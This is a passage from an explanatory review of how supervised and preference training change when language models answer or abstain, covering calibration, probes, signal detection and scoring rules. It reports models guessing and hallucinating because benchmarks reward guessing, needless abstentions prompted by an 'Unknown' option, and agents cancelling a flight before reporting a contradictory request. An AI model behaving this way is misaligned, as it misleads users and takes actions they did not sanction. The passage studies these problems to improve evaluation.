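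Xiao and colleagues measured the calibration of four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They defined a model's confidence in an option as the probability of that option's letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. However, this range isn't typical of preference-trained models, because the team chose these four partly for their poor calibration and found that Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated.

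Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training exaggerates raters' preferences. If raters favour one response over another 70% of the time, the trained model may come to favour it nearly always. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

Much of the overconfidence was easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes the model less confident without changing any answer. For the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced ECE from 0.195 to 0.113. Further supervised training on just 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced ECE to 0.024 and raised accuracy slightly, from 62.3% to 64.1%.

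### SFT and DPO from the same starting model

Xie and colleagues provide a more direct comparison of training methods. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three separate ways on the same data, with SFT, DPO or the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Four of the seven tasks were classification, for which confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model first answered, then received the question "Is this answer correct?" Its confidence was

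P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT produced much better calibration and discrimination than DPO. But DPO didn't make calibration worse than in the starting model, although the paper's summary says it degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower expected calibration error (ECE) after DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. This can't explain the result on trivia questions without supporting text, where accuracy fell by about 1 point but ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172.

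The fall in average AUROC after DPO comes almost entirely from the GSM8K maths problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed. The DPO model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so the AUROC estimate for that task rests on few errors. On the trivia questions, which are closer to the case of the composer's teacher, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that DPO damages a model's ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge.

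SFT should produce better calibrated verdicts than reinforcement learning. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of answer are right, and the model can't tell which. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, just as it was lowest earlier when the model copied the rate of refusals in its data. A reward for correct verdicts is highest when the model always says "Yes", which is right in 70% of cases. Saying "Yes" only 70% of the time is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards certainty unless something else, such as a penalty for moving away from the old model, counteracts this.

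*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) generalizes this argument and predicts that models trained with the next-token loss will be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, at least on familiar kinds of data and when the model can predict from a question how it is likely to answer. The theory doesn't predict the same calibration after preference training or verified-answer training, but it doesn't rule that out.

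Results for SFT vary. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that SFT reduced ECE to about 7% on one task and 4% on another and also helped on unfamiliar data, while GRPO gave higher accuracy but little or no improvement in calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT can make calibration significantly worse than in the pretrained model. The content of the supervised examples probably matters a great deal. Xie and colleagues trained on examples of the test tasks and of judging answers, which ordinary instruction data may lack.

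Each method started from the same finished assistant, which had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison also doesn't test DPO after SFT.

### Measures that can move apart

If the choir secretary asks who taught an obscure composer, an evaluator can measure the model's confidence in several ways:

- token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer;
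- stated confidence is what it tells the user, such as "I'm about 60% sure";
- agreement is how often it names the same teacher when asked repeatedly.

The decision to answer is separate from all of these. A model may name the same teacher in all ten samples and still say it is unsure, or it may give a low-probability name without a caveat.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that token probability and agreement can change very differently. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, and measured confidence in each answer as the average probability per token. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. The last three rows below are calculated from their counts for Llama 3.1 8B.

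| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| ECE | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Answers with at least 95% confidence | 1,444 | 5,592 |
| Share of those that were right | 97% | 89% |
| Share of all other answers that were right | 52% | 31% |

The tuned model was far more overconfident, but its token probabilities were still informative. Answers in its high-confidence group were almost three times as likely to be right as answers outside it. Agreement among sampled answers, measured by semantic entropy, was a much worse guide to correctness. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and is high when they are spread over many groups. Its AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained models but 0.51, about chance, for tuned ones, so wrong answers had become about as consistent as right ones. The paper describes the repeated sampling only for confident errors, so it is unclear how far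 this result applies to other questions.

Some of the overconfidence came from the prompt format. The pretrained models' prompts included a few example questions, while the tuned models' prompts used their usual chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the same kind of prompt as the pretrained ones, about 50% to 85% of the increase in confident errors disappeared. Training also contributed, since confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before tuning.

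In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested the step from SFT to DPO more directly by drawing ten responses to each question from the pretrained, SFT and DPO stages of Zephyr, a Mistral model. The share of questions on which all ten responses fell into a single group was 0% for the pretrained model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Average token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability at each step, fell from 1.06 after SFT to 0.78 after DPO. Both changes suggest that DPO made the responses more uniform, although they still fell into more than one group on 96% of questions.

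When all ten responses to a question agree, the agreement score is the same for every such question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In a larger test on TruthfulQA, this happened on 40% of questions. Token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 on those questions, slightly better than chance. How often all responses agree depends heavily on the training recipe. Liu found that they fell into a single group on only 0.5% of questions for Tülu 3 after DPO and verified-answer training. An evaluator relying on repeated sampling would therefore lose much more information with some assistants than with others.

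SFT can make one confidence score more useful and another less useful, even when both are based on the same output. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), SFT on reading-comprehension questions improved how well average token probability separated good outputs from bad ones, from 0.06 to 0.35 on one measure. Another confidence score fell from 0.09 to −0.24 on the same measure. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's confidence can be useful before it reasons and unreliable afterward, or the reverse.

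Improvements in stated confidence are similarly limited as evidence of self-knowledge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to report its confidence as a percentage based on how many of its ten sampled answers had been correct. The planned experiment failed, but when the model was trained without one of the data filters, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on new questions. The paper cautions that the model may only have learned to put into words a signal already present in its samples.

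Concentrating a model's probabilities on fewer options can also affect whether it answers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after SFT concentrated the probabilities of the first token. Refusals often begin with different words from answers, so a model that slightly favoured answering before this training could almost stop refusing under ordinary sampling, even if its information about the question hadn't changed. This effect on refusals is an inference, because the paper didn't measure them.

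### Familiarity and unanswerability inside the model

Researchers can also look for doubt in a model's activations, often with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some property from them. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) used this approach to look in overconfident models' hidden states for information about whether a question can be answered. If a probe can recover this information, the model may have detected that a question was unanswerable and still answered it. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

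In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break a pretrained model's activations into directions. Some of these directions indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film, well enough to recall facts about it. Intervening on the same directions in the chat version of the model affected whether it refused to answer. The directions also disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

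The autoencoders were trained only on the pretrained model, so the sign of familiarity must have existed before any chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, a model only has to learn to connect refusing to a sign it already has, rather than learn from refusals what it knows. This could explain how Kang and colleagues' models learned through imitation to say "I don't know" selectively.

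Anthropic traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and proposed a more specific mechanism. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, but when it recognised a name, "known entity" circuits overrode the default, sometimes wrongly. A review of the paper gives Michael Jordan as an example of a name that inhibits the default refusal. It adds that the name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to do the same even when the model lacks the fact in question.

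A question about the composer's teacher could cause the same error. A model that has seen the composer's name on many concert programmes may recognise it and suppress its default refusal without knowing who the teacher was, and so invent one.

If this account is right, training could make a model more willing to answer without changing its internal familiarity signal. It could weaken the default refusal or lower the level of familiarity needed to override it. But Lindsey and colleagues studied a finished model, so their account can't establish whether SFT or preference training set the strength of the default.

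### What training preserves

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The three resulting "truthfulness directions" were very similar.

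A probe built from the pretrained model's direction also worked on the trained models. It correctly classified 85.3% of statements about cities in the SFT model and 95.9% in the finished one, compared with 84.5% and 94.7% for probes built from those models. The difference was under 4 percentage points on all six sets of statements. The researchers then added or subtracted the direction to switch a model's verdict between true and false. The pretrained model's direction worked about as well for this in the SFT and finished models as their own directions did.

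The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused harmful requests after Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction from its activations, and how often it refused harmless requests after they added one.

| Source of the refusal direction | Refuses harmful requests after removal | Refuses harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|
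| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Pretrained model | 95% | 8% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct itself | 1% | 100% |

So the internal sign of truth stayed almost the same while the mechanism for refusing changed, which could reflect a changed threshold. The result is only suggestive for hard prompts, because the refusals were of harmful requests. Suresh and colleagues found a refusal direction for unanswerable questions in image models, but didn't trace it across stages of training. An internal sign that a simple statement is true also differs from a sign that the model can answer an obscure question. And Meta didn't build its Instruct model from the Tülu SFT model, so the two aren't consecutive stages of training.

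Two other papers do compare successive stages of a single training recipe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on the pretrained, SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3. Post-training lowered the probes' error regardless of the number of labelled examples, so the internal sign of truth became easier to detect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Olmo 2 7B for information the model had to track within a prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% with SFT, then levelled off. Failures to recall the information fell from 194 in 400 to 58 with SFT, then to 49 with DPO and 48 with verified-answer training. DPO therefore had little effect on either measure.

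The same paper found that over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, recall in a demanding version of the task fell from 59% to 51%, while probe accuracy had no clear trend. A model can therefore become worse at acting on information that a probe can still read.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that models retain an internal warning of not knowing. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, right and wrong predictions developed similarly and settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers. The researchers conclude that confident errors have no early warning sign. But the logit lens shows only which token each layer predicts, and a probe trained to detect unfamiliar names might find a sign that it misses. Selecting only answers with high final confidence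 also makes the right and wrong predictions more alike.

### From an internal sign to a decision

If a model answers more after preference training but still has an internal sign of not knowing, the training has most likely changed how the model acts on that sign, and its choices may no longer follow it. If a good probe can no longer find the sign, the model has probably become worse at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

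Suppose a probe separates 50 familiar questions from 50 unfamiliar ones equally well before and after DPO. The SFT model answers 40 of the familiar questions and 10 of the unfamiliar ones. If the DPO model answers 46 and 21, the odds of answering have roughly tripled in both groups, as a lower threshold would predict. If it instead answers 37 and 30, the total is still 67, but the model discriminates much less between familiar and unfamiliar questions when choosing which to answer, even though the probe still separates them just as well.

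None of these studies makes that comparison before and after preference training. The Olmo experiments cover both stages, but they probe for the truth of statements and for information within a prompt, and they don't relate the results to which questions the models decline. Ferrando and colleagues connect familiarity to refusal, but they compare a pretrained model with a chat model. The internal evidence therefore makes a lower threshold plausible but doesn't establish that preference training lowers it.

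## How to tell the explanations apart

To find out why a preference-tuned model answers many prompts that the supervised model it was trained from does not, an evaluator has to measure separately what each model can do and which prompts it attempts. The order of the steps matters because an early mistake can look like a real difference between the models in a later step.

### Ruling out false blanks

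Some blanks come from the test setup. Chat models take each message inside a fixed pattern of special markers, called the chat template, which may differ between two versions of one model. Given the wrong template, a model may end its response immediately. The software also stops generating at certain tokens, so if a line break is one of them and the model starts with a line break, the answer will be blank. Length limits and filters can also cause blanks.

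The evaluator should save the raw output, including special tokens, and the software's recorded reason for stopping. Each prompt that produced a blank should then be rerun with the template published for that model version, a longer output limit and, where possible, no filter. A few very easy prompts, such as asking for the sum of two and two, make a useful control because difficulty can't explain a blank answer to them.

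Some blanks will remain, and evaluators disagree about how to score them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts an empty or truncated answer as an error, while the grading prompt in AA-Omniscience treats an empty response as not attempted. If one model produces more blanks than the other, the scoring rule can determine which looks better, so it is safest to give blanks their own category and compute the results both ways.

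### Labelling the responses

The other non-answers need labels too. Wen and colleagues list five ways models express abstention: saying they can't help, disputing the question, giving several views without choosing one, answering cautiously with a warning, and admitting they don't know. Only the last bears directly on whether the model recognises gaps in its knowledge. Disputing the question is the right response to a false premise, and a cautious answer may still be wrong.

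How replies are labelled can matter as much as the categories. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 open checkpoints from the SFT, preference and final stages of four training recipes. A language model graded each reply by its content and classed about 20% of the replies to one type of prompt as abstentions. More than a third of these didn't declare an abstention in their first sentence. For three of the four recipes, including Tülu 3, this was true of nearly all abstentions, so a search for refusal phrases at the start of each reply would have found almost none. On a random sample of 240 replies, the grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97% of the time, while a program that matched phrases and answers agreed 84% of the time.

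Preference training can change how a model words its refusals, as Cheng and colleagues found, so a labelling method that works for the SFT model may fail for the preference-tuned model. The evaluator should check a sample from each model by hand, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The evaluator should give both models the same prompts, system prompt and decoding settings, then count the prompts on which the response changed. This count can reveal far more change than the overall refusal rates do.

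McNemar's test shows whether such changes could be due to chance. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, used it to compare responses to the same questions under two prompts, and it works equally well for two models. The test ignores every prompt on which both models did the same thing. If m prompts changed from a non-answer to an answer and n changed the other way, the statistic is

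(m − n)² / (m + n)

In McNemar's test, which compares how many prompts changed in each direction, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20. If 30 prompts changed one way and 10 the other, the value is 10, which is strong evidence of a real change. If 110 changed one way and 90 the other, the net change is still 20 prompts, but the value is only 2.

### Making both models answer everything

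Next, the evaluator repeats every prompt with an instruction to give a best answer and never abstain. The share of right answers measures the model's competence. If the preference-tuned model gets more right than the supervised model under this instruction, greater competence may explain some of the extra answers it gives when it is free to decline.

A poor score is ambiguous unless the model is also tested with an instruction to answer every question. When Moon stated a rule that penalised errors, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than a model that never answered. The cause could have been poor selection of which questions to answer, or limited knowledge. When told to answer everything, the checkpoints got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so limited knowledge was a large part of the problem.

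The forced answers also show which questions each model would get right, which the later steps depend on. However, a model may give one name when it must answer and another when it is free to decline. Moon found that, for every 100 abstentions, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers than a ranking of their answers by confidence would have. With two other ways of handling answers that differed between prompts, the figure was about 1 and about 15. An evaluator should therefore repeat the analysis using only the prompts on which the answer stayed the same.

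Short free-text answers work best for this step. On true-or-false questions, a model that knows nothing still gets half of its forced answers right.

### Four models with the same knowledge

The following example is invented. Four models receive 1,000 prompts, and each would get 600 right if it had to answer them all. These 600 are the model's "known" prompts, and the other 400 are "unknown". The SFT model answers 300 prompts, 270 correctly and 30 wrongly. Models A, B and C are preference-trained versions, and each answers 600 prompts:

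- A gets 540 right and 60 wrong;
- B gets 476 right and 124 wrong;
- C gets 360 right and 240 wrong.

All four models are equally competent, so competence can't explain the extra answers. The remaining explanations are how well each model separates prompts it knows from prompts it doesn't, and how readily it answers. Signal detection theory gives a separate measure of each.

Suppose a model has an internal score for each prompt that tends to be higher when its answer would be right. The scores for known prompts form a bell curve, and those for unknown prompts form another with the same width but a lower average. The model answers when the score is above a cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score is useless for deciding which prompts to answer.

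An evaluator can't see the scores, but can work out d′ from the answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which in this setting are

d′ = z(K) − z(U)

criterion = −½ × [z(K) + z(U)]

K is the share of known prompts that the model answers, and U is the share of unknown prompts it answers. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive value means the model is biased towards not answering.

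The SFT model answers 270 of its 600 known prompts (45%) and 30 of its 400 unknown ones (7.5%). Its d′ is therefore −0.126 − (−1.440) ≈ 1.31.

In model B, preference training only lowers the cut-off, without changing either curve, until the model answers 600 prompts. The cut-off is then 0.818 standard deviations below the average for known prompts and 0.496 above the average for unknown ones, so the averages are still 1.314 apart. The model answers 79.3% of the known prompts and 31% of the unknown ones, which gives 476 right answers and 124 wrong ones.

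| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of attempts wrong | d′ | Criterion | Score with −1 per error | Score with −3 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 270 | 30 | 10% | 1.31 | 0.78 | 240 | 180 |
| A | 540 | 60 | 10% | 2.32 | −0.12 | 480 | 360 |
| B | 476 | 124 | 21% | 1.31 | −0.16 | 352 | 104 |
| C | 360 | 240 | 40% | 0 | −0.25 | 120 | −360 |

A and the SFT model get the same share of their attempts wrong, so that figure alone doesn't show A's much better discrimination. A also answers more readily. If it had kept the SFT model's criterion, its better discrimination would have produced only about 388 right answers and 10 wrong ones. C answers 60% of the known prompts and 60% of the unknown ones, as it would if it chose prompts at random.

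In the last two columns, a right answer scores 1 point, a non-answer scores 0, and an error loses either 1 point or 3. A scores higher than the SFT model under both penalties, and C scores lower under both. B scores higher when the penalty is 1 point and lower when it is 3. B has 206 more right answers and 94 more wrong ones than the SFT model, so the two would tie at a penalty of 206/94, or about 2.2 points. Whether B's greater willingness to answer is an improvement therefore depends on how serious errors are for the user. B would probably suit someone who plans to check every answer, but probably not the choir secretary if she sends the programme straight to the printer.

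In the same example, greater competence would mean that the model knows the answers to more prompts. If training raised the number of known prompts to 700 and left the two answering rates at 45% and 7.5%, the model would give 315 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, with no change in d′ or in the criterion.

### How far to trust d′

Dong and colleagues describe two real models that differ in this way on When2Call, a benchmark where models decide whether to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

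In the same study, the researchers added a direction to a model's activations that made it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. In four models, this training shifted the criterion without significantly changing discrimination. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. The experiment did not involve preference training, but it makes a change like the one from the SFT model to B plausible.

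The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which the widths differ. In that case, lowering the cut-off can change d′ by itself. If the known curve in the example were 25% wider than the unknown one, lowering the SFT model's cut-off until it answered 600 prompts would give about 459 right answers and 141 wrong ones. Its d′ would appear to fall from 1.31 to 1.10 even though the curves stayed the same. If the model gives confidence scores, AUROC avoids the equal-width assumption.

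The number of prompts also matters because it affects sampling error. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the SFT model's d′ is roughly 1.1 to 1.5. With 100 prompts in the same proportions, it would be about 0.7 to 2.0, and a difference as large as the one between A and B would be barely detectable.

The results also apply only to the prompts in the test. As Dong and colleagues point out, the criterion depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, so its values on different benchmarks can't be compared. Discrimination also varies between tasks. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, and in the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came during SFT. But when the models judged whether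 negated statements were true, post-training corrected several models' answers. A change in d′ on trivia may therefore be a poor guide to how a model decides which timetables to attempt.

### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows the trade-off at every cut-off between coverage, the share of prompts a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks all the forced answers by confidence, withholds the least confident first, and calculates the risk among the remaining answers at each step. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use accuracy instead of risk and average it over all the shares of answers that could be withheld.

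In the invented example, the SFT model's curve passes through 10% risk at 30% coverage, 21% at 60% and 40% at full coverage. B is the 60% point on this curve, so it has only moved along it. A has 10% risk at 60% coverage, well below the curve. C has 40% risk at 60% coverage, the same as answering everything, so withholding answers doesn't reduce its risk.

A curve drawn from confidence scores shows what decisions based on those scores could achieve. The model's actual decisions give a single point, which may lie above the curve if the model chooses less well than its scores allow. Decisions should also be compared at equal coverage. Moon compared the models' own decisions, under a prompt that offered the reply "I abstain", with an outside rule that released an answer only when the model's corrected confidence was above 50%. The rule released 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. The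 models answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The rule scored higher overall, but at equal coverage Moon found no clear difference in how well the rule and the models chose, so the rule's advantage came mostly from answering more questions.

Curves can also mislead on unfamiliar prompts. When Moon fitted the confidence correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which included many more obscure facts, a rule with a 75% cut-off scored worse than never answering. To know how a model handles unfamiliar prompts, an evaluator has to measure risk on such prompts.

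### Telling the model what an error costs

B would be less of a problem if it became more cautious when the user said that errors were expensive. To test this, the evaluator can state a penalty in the prompt and see whether the model's decisions change. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, the earlier formula for the answering threshold becomes

λ / (1 + λ)

This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. As the penalty rises, a model that follows the rule should answer fewer prompts, and only the ones it is most confident about.

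Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% under penalties of 10 or more, when it should have answered only if it was at least 91% sure. Only 19% of its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence.

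Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. This explains only part of the failure, because the models' stated confidence was also far too high to support good decisions at these penalties. When an outside rule applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence, every model's score on the hard questions rose, with GPT-5-nano's going from −0.688 to −0.004. But every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by never answering.

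Moon found that offering a way to abstain affects abstention much more than changing the threshold does. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. An evaluator who tested only one threshold and saw 91% abstention might well have concluded that the models were following the rule.

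Two results count against the explanation that the models judged nearly every answer to be less than 50% likely to be right, which would make abstaining at every threshold consistent. Without the added line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, although a stricter threshold should not reduce abstention. On an average of 13.5% of questions, the models also declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one, which no model following the rule with fixed beliefs would do.

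In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Some partly used their own estimate instead of the probability supplied, so the test doesn't entirely isolate the comparison. The models were also small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

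Between the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints, confidence on multiple-choice questions rose relative to accuracy by an average of 9 points, and it rose in all four recipes, while accuracy hardly changed. After a temperature correction, AUROC differed between the stages by less than 0.02, so preference training made these models more confident without making their confidence much better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This pattern would lead to a model like B if decisions to answer followed confidence, though multiple-choice confidence isn't itself a decision to answer.

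### Scores that reward guessing

Plain accuracy hides most of these differences. In the invented example, A gets 540 right, but a model that guesses on every prompt gets 600 and ranks first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in general terms in *Why language models hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini. Accuracy gives errors and abstentions the same score, so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. The same is true of the plain reward in verified-answer training.

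"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade responses only as right or wrong. In the other, WildBench, a language model grades responses using a scoring guide, which may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer with invented details. The paper infers that developers who optimise for such scores will produce models that guess. It also argues that a few extra hallucination tests won't change this while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

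The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The invented example uses the penalties for thresholds of 50% and 75%, which are 1 and 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%). B's additional answers are right 69% of the time, so they raise its score at the 50% threshold and lower it at the 75% threshold. Neither B nor the SFT model is better in general if a benchmark doesn't state its penalty. With a stated penalty, a single model could be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

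The argument has weaknesses as an explanation of why preference-trained models answer more. It shows what accuracy scores reward, but benchmark scores affect a model only when developers use them to choose its data, rewards or final version. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive. The argument also applies to both supervised and preference-trained models, so it predicts a difference between them only if developers put more weight on accuracy during preference training, or if the rewards used in that stage treat errors and abstentions equally.

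The remedy also assumes that a model can follow a stated threshold, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*. According to Moon, in its case study four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that never answers. Stating the threshold would still reveal these failures, even if it didn't correct them.

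The 2025 paper also acknowledges that scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedges, requests for clarification and differences in how serious an error is. A model that asks what the dog weighs might therefore score no higher than one that gives up.

### When the prompt causes the abstention

Some tests make abstaining easier by adding "Unknown" to the possible answers, and this can greatly change the results. Ling and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic puzzles, each with the answer true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On ordinary four-option questions, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

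When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose these nearly as often, and one wrote in its reasoning that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models seem to have treated any third option as a way to decline.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the puzzles on which the models had chosen "Unknown", without offering that option. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models were biased toward abstaining, not unable to solve the puzzles. But guessing alone would get 50% right. If the models knew a share k of these answers and guessed the rest, they would get k + (1 − k)/2 right, which makes k about 32%. Roughly a third of the abstentions were therefore needless, and the others could reflect real uncertainty.

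GPT-5.4-nano illustrates the difficulty. On one of the two puzzle sets, it chose "Unknown" 69% of the time, which the paper calls its clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But without that option, it got only 52.5% of the puzzles where it had chosen "Unknown" right, which is no better than guessing. When it chose to answer with the option available, about 76% of its answers were right, so its abstentions on this set look fairly sensible.

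The models also chose "Unknown" on 85% of the puzzles where it was correct and 34.5% of the others. That is a d′ of about 1.4, so although having the option made the models more willing to abstain, their choice still carried information about whether "Unknown" was correct.

The size of this effect may differ between training stages, which matters when comparing them. In Olmo 3 7B, offering "Unknown" raised the model's internal preference for that word much more after SFT than in the pretrained version. A version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model showed almost no rise. Ling and colleagues didn't test a version trained by DPO. If preference training weakens the effect, the SFT model would abstain more than the preference-trained model when offered "Unknown", even if the two behaved alike on ordinary prompts. The evaluator should therefore run the comparison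 with and without the option, and preferably also with a meaningless word in its place.

Preferences for particular words can also distort tests that ask for a yes or no. Dong and colleagues asked each question about acting in two versions, so that "yes" meant acting in one and not acting in the other. Of the 16 models that had seemed reluctant to act, four mainly preferred the word "no", while the other 12 were still reluctant.

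### Testing overcompliance with pairs

Model C's many wrong answers don't prove overcompliance. Every prompt in the example is a legitimate question with a right answer, so attempting it is never wrong in itself. C fails to separate the facts it knows from those it doesn't, but it might still ask for the dog's weight, correct a false premise and refuse a dangerous request. Model A might do none of these things, even though it judges very well which facts it knows. C's d′ could also be zero because the prompts are so alike that nothing distinguishes the ones it would get right from the rest.

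Testing for overcompliance takes prompts that the model should not answer as asked. Each needs a partner that differs as little as possible and deserves an answer:

- missing information: how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, paired with the same question about a dog that weighs 12 kg;
- false premise: when Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, paired with when Twain wrote it;
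- prohibited: how to get into a neighbour's locked house unnoticed, paired with how to get into one's own house after losing the key.

If a test included only tasks that a model should refuse, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the version where it should and declines or asks for clarification in the version where it should not. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. One that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

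Liu and colleagues also report how often an agent declined correctly among the pairs where it had succeeded at the legitimate task, so that it gets no credit for declining something it couldn't have done anyway. For tasks that change something, they checked the agent's actions as well as its final message, because some agents cancelled a flight before reporting that the request was contradictory.

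Pairs also show whether overcompliance is part of a general rise in willingness to answer. Suppose the SFT model answers 70 of 100 legitimate prompts and 20 of their 100 partners, which it should decline. Its d′ is about 1.4. If the preference-trained model answers 90 and 45, d′ is still about 1.4, so the model has become readier to answer both kinds of prompt but no worse at telling them apart. If it answers 72 and 45, d′ falls to about 0.7, so it has become worse at telling them apart, and nearly all the new answers are to prompts it should decline.

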